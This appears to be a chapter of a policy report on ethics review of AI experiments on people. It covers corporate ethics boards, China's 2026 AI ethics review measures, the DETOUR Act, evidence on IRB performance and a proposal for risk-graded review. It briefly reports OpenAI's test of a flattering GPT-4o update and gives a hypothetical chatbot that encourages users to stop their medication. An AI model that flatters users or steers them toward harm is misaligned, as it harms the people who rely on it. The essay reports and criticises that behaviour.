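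Axon, the company that makes Tasers, had an outside ethics board that could advise the company but not block its projects. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited pilot of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it would develop the drones anyway. Nine members resigned and the company paused the project, but a board can apply that pressure only once. Albert and colleagues also list Facebook's internal IRB and Google's advisory council among the industry's failures. Google dissolved its council in 2019, about a week after announcing it, when employees objected to one of the members.

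In 2025 and 2026, as before, the most detailed policies that leading developers published were about how they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Those policies cover dangers such as biological weapons and hacking, but include little about when users should have a choice about being in an A/B test, or who outside the product team reviews the plan. OpenAI's policy once covered the risk that a model would be too persuasive, but the company removed that category in April 2025, saying it would handle persuasion by other means. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had approval from an ethics board (IRB) for their month-long study of ChatGPT users, but OpenAI has disclosed no ethics review of its test of the flattering GPT-4o update.

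Governments review their own tests too. For *REALITYTEST* (2026), researchers at AISI asked about 750 people in 49 countries how they would find out whether they were talking to an AI. A committee for research with human participants, inside the UK's science department, reviewed the study's ethics and data protection and approved it. Participants consented in writing and earned £12 an hour. These safeguards are proportionate for a harmless survey. But the consent form listed the lead researcher as the contact for concerns, and also for formal complaints from anyone still unhappy. If the committee had wanted to follow up, it would at least have asked to receive complaints itself.

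The committee's remit has a larger gap. AISI's hacking exercise of July 2026 had no human participants, so the committee would have had no obvious reason to see the plan.

### Conferences as reviewers

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which can reject a paper on ethical grounds. The NeurIPS conference tells authors whose work involves people to follow their institution's review process. If their institution has none, they can use an "equivalent informal process", for example with their peers.

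*HABIT* (2026), which presents a dataset for training robots to work around people, shows what can pass as equivalent to IRB review. Three people reviewed the plan before data collection and signed a record covering six kinds of risk. One was an ethics reviewer from outside the data collection team, one checked data security, and the third was the project's own principal investigator. An IRB would not let someone with that stake in the project take part in the decision.

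Some researchers have no access to an ethics board. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a study, run without backing from an employer or institution, in which 121 people spent about 11 minutes deciding what an AI assistant was allowed to do. The study had no ethics review for this reason, but participants gave informed consent and the risk was slight. Openly disclosing the lack of review is better than describing an informal talk with a colleague as one.

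In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) of Google DeepMind measured how often researchers report consent and ethics review. McKee used a language model to analyze every paper from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS (2021 and 2022) and AAAI (2021 to 2023). Roughly 9% of the papers used new data collected from people.

| Papers with human participants that reported | NeurIPS | AAAI | Both, weighted |
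|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ethical review | 53.6% | 9.9% | 25.8% |
| Consent | 43.8% | 2.6% | 17.5% |
| Payment | 33.6% | 19.5% | 24.6% |

Some of the papers that did not mention ethics review must have had it, and others described work that was exempt. The gap between the conferences is still striking, probably in part because NeurIPS asks about ethics approval in the checklist that authors complete. Reporting was no better in smaller samples. Albert and colleagues read seven papers on clothing, glasses and other items meant to fool cameras that detect or recognise people. None of the papers discussed consent procedures or formal approval, although one team had shone infrared light at people's faces and said it kept the number of volunteers low because of possible medical risks.

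Conference reviewers see the work only after the test is over, so they can punish a bad test but not prevent it. They may not even notice the problem, as when a leading security conference accepted the University of Minnesota's paper on flawed Linux patches, which the researchers later withdrew. Conferences also can't penalise a company that never submits a paper.

### China's rules for companies

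China now requires companies to have some AI work reviewed, whoever funds it. Ten government bodies issued trial measures that took effect in spring 2026, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates them in full. The measures apply to AI research and development that may pose ethical risks in areas such as human dignity, health or public order. Universities, companies and other organisations doing AI work must set up ethics committees that include experts in AI, ethics and law. Organisations without a suitable committee must use an outside service centre, as must people who belong to no organisation, like the independent researcher with 121 participants.

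On paper, the committees have all five powers. The project leader must submit the plan, the data sources, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee then normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or refuse. It must check approved projects at least every 12 months and can suspend or end them.

In China, a second set of experts, organised by the government, must re-examine projects on an official list. The list covers systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health, systems that can sway public opinion, and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at stake. Committees must check these projects every six months. But a project can skip the second examination if another approval process already covers ethics, as the licensing of generative AI services may do.

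The main weakness is that the first committee works for the company it reviews. The measures tell organisations to ensure its independence, but a member who stops a profitable product still has to work there afterwards. The company also makes the initial decision about whether its project poses an ethical risk. And the measures serve the state as well as the people being tested. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the 2025 draft, says committees must confirm that a technology does not undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. A committee with that task might refuse a test merely because it is awkward for officials, yet readily approve one that is bad for users.

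It is too early to know how often committees will refuse their own employers. China's industry ministry launched a pilot programme in May (Xinhua, *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services*, 2026) and in August was still organising cities to try out the reviews (姜, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*, 2026).

On 30 November China's science ministry added guidelines for developers of intelligent robots. The guidelines cover ethics review and informed consent. Developers of companion robots should assess whether people will become attached and find it hard to leave. According to 中国宁波网's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026), they must not treat longer use or stronger attachment as a goal to optimise. A reviewer applying that standard to chatbots would have had a clear reason to question an A/B test that counted daily return visits as success.

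### Proposals for American companies

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed a year before the dispute over Facebook's experiment on emotions that companies voluntarily set up small boards, modelled on IRBs, to review research on their customers. *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (Calo, 2013) observed that academics must justify an experiment on people to a board even if they mean to help those people, while companies need not, even if they mean to profit at their expense. Jules Polonetsky, Omer Tene and Joseph Jerome later developed the idea for data research outside universities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Beyond the Common Rule*.

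After the dispute, Calo wrote to a journalist that Facebook would have fared better with such a board, because it would have had fixed criteria and a record of when and why it approved the study (Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy* reproduces the remark). That would probably have helped Facebook, but a board the company had chosen might well have approved the experiment, and users would still have known nothing about it.

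The DETOUR Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer first introduced in 2019, would have required the largest online services to have an independent review board approve each behavioural or psychological experiment on their users before it began and review it periodically. It would also have made it illegal to "subdivide or segment consumers of online services into groups" for such experiments without each user's informed consent, as American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* quotes it. Under the 2021 text on the U.S. Senate website, a company that found it had obtained consent improperly would have had two business days to fix this before it had to delete the users' data or, if it could not delete the data, end the experiment.

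American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objected that the bill massively extended the power of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. The bill's wording was so broad that, depending on how the commission read "behavioral", Google might have needed every user's consent to compare shades of blue. Its most serious weakness was that the company itself would have designated the "independent" board, and the 2023 version kept that arrangement.

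Congress never passed the DETOUR Act. A House version from December 2020 died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB8975* (2020), and AGORA's *DETOUR Act* (2023) lists the 2023 Senate bill as defunct.

### How well review boards work

Extending review to companies makes sense only if review works, and the evidence from medicine is discouraging. In 2006, Lee Green and colleagues reported on sending one low-risk observational study to the boards of 43 clinics for American veterans. One board exempted it, ten gave it expedited review, 31 required full review, and one rejected it as too dangerous. Approval took 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286, and the team spent about 4,680 staff hours on the process.

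The same plan can hardly be both exempt and too dangerous to allow, even if reasonable people can disagree about risk. Since 2020, the government has dealt with part of the problem by requiring most federally funded studies at several American sites to use a single board. This saves time but also hides the disagreement, since nobody learns what the other 42 boards would have decided.

In a 2005 survey of academic medical centres, the median cost of running an ethics board was roughly $740,000 a year. That is a lot for a hospital or a start-up but very little for a company training frontier models.

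Commercial boards, which charge a fee, are usually faster. In 2009 congressional investigators tested three of them by submitting a study of an invented surgical gel from a fictitious company. Two boards refused the study, and one reviewer called it the worst he had seen. The third approved it. A company that can choose its board can keep applying until one approves its study.

Hardly anyone has measured whether ethics boards prevent harm. Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed the research on institutional review boards in 2011 and found plenty of evidence of delay and inconsistency, but no good evidence on how well boards protect people. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was still urging the health department to work out how to measure this. There is little record of the dangerous studies that boards have stopped or improved, so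 the evidence probably understates what boards achieve, though nobody can say by how much.

### The case against outside review, and the case for it

Critics of ethics boards have good arguments. A delay of 286 days is longer than many AI models stay in use, and a board that mainly checks consent forms might have approved the test of OpenAI's flattering update. Speed also matters for safety. If engineers discover that a chatbot is encouraging users to stop taking their medication, they need to try a correction at once, because a month's wait would leave people with the faulty version. China's measures allow for urgent cases with an emergency procedure that normally takes no more than 72 hours.

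The most serious objection is that review would discourage safety testing, just as the EU's conditions for real-world trials may lead companies to skip the trials. This objection is strong if the rule applies only to research, but much weaker if it applies whenever a company exposes people to an unproven system in a way that could seriously hurt them, because the company could not then avoid review by not measuring the results.

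Supporters reply that developers cannot judge their own tests impartially, even if their staff are decent. OpenAI's decision to go ahead with the GPT-4o update despite its own testers' doubts supports this. McKee points out that a task can serve a company's goals without being in the participants' interests, and that confidentiality agreements may make participants afraid to report harm. Linnet Taylor, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that people often cannot see large experiments run on them, and that regulators still have a duty to scrutinise these experiments.

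A company's employees usually know more about the system than outside reviewers do, but they also have more to lose by refusing to approve a test. A sensible arrangement would have the company's experts explain the risks to reviewers whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch. A regulator would struggle to read thousands of test plans, but it can check whether the reviewers are doing their job.

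### Graded review

Large online companies each run more than 10,000 experiments a year, so no board could examine them all. Grading tests by risk would concentrate review on the few that could do serious damage. For the lowest-risk tests, a company would only register what will change, for how many people, what might go wrong and who can stop the test. The test could then start immediately, and a single entry could cover a whole class of trivial tests, such as layout changes. Medium-risk tests would need a quick review by one or two trained people outside the product team. The highest-risk tests would need advance approval from an independent board.

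Tiered ethics review already exists. American boards distinguish exempt, expedited and full review. In China, two committee members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, but it goes to the full committee if either has doubts or the two disagree.

Someone has to assign the grade, and a company will tend to find its own tests harmless. American regulators faced the same problem when they considered an online tool that would have let researchers decide for themselves that their studies were exempt, and they left it out of the revised Common Rule. Grades should therefore depend as far as possible on facts that an outsider can check. An outsider can more easily verify whether a test could cut off someone's benefits, or whether an agent can email strangers, than a company's estimate that the risk is "low". China's list is less helpful here, because almost any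 popular chatbot can influence public opinion to some degree.

The regulator would then audit a sample of registered tests and fine companies that had graded them too low. For tests with the highest grade, it could also assign the ethics board and collect the fee, so that companies could not seek out a lenient board. China has a modest rule of this kind, which bars a service centre from carrying out both the first review and the re-examination of the same project.

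Grades also need to change when new information arrives. OpenAI might honestly have registered its GPT-4o update as a minor change in style, but the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone was uneasy about it. In China, one reviewer's doubt is enough to trigger a full review. Under a similar rule, the team's unease would have sent the update to people who could refuse it.
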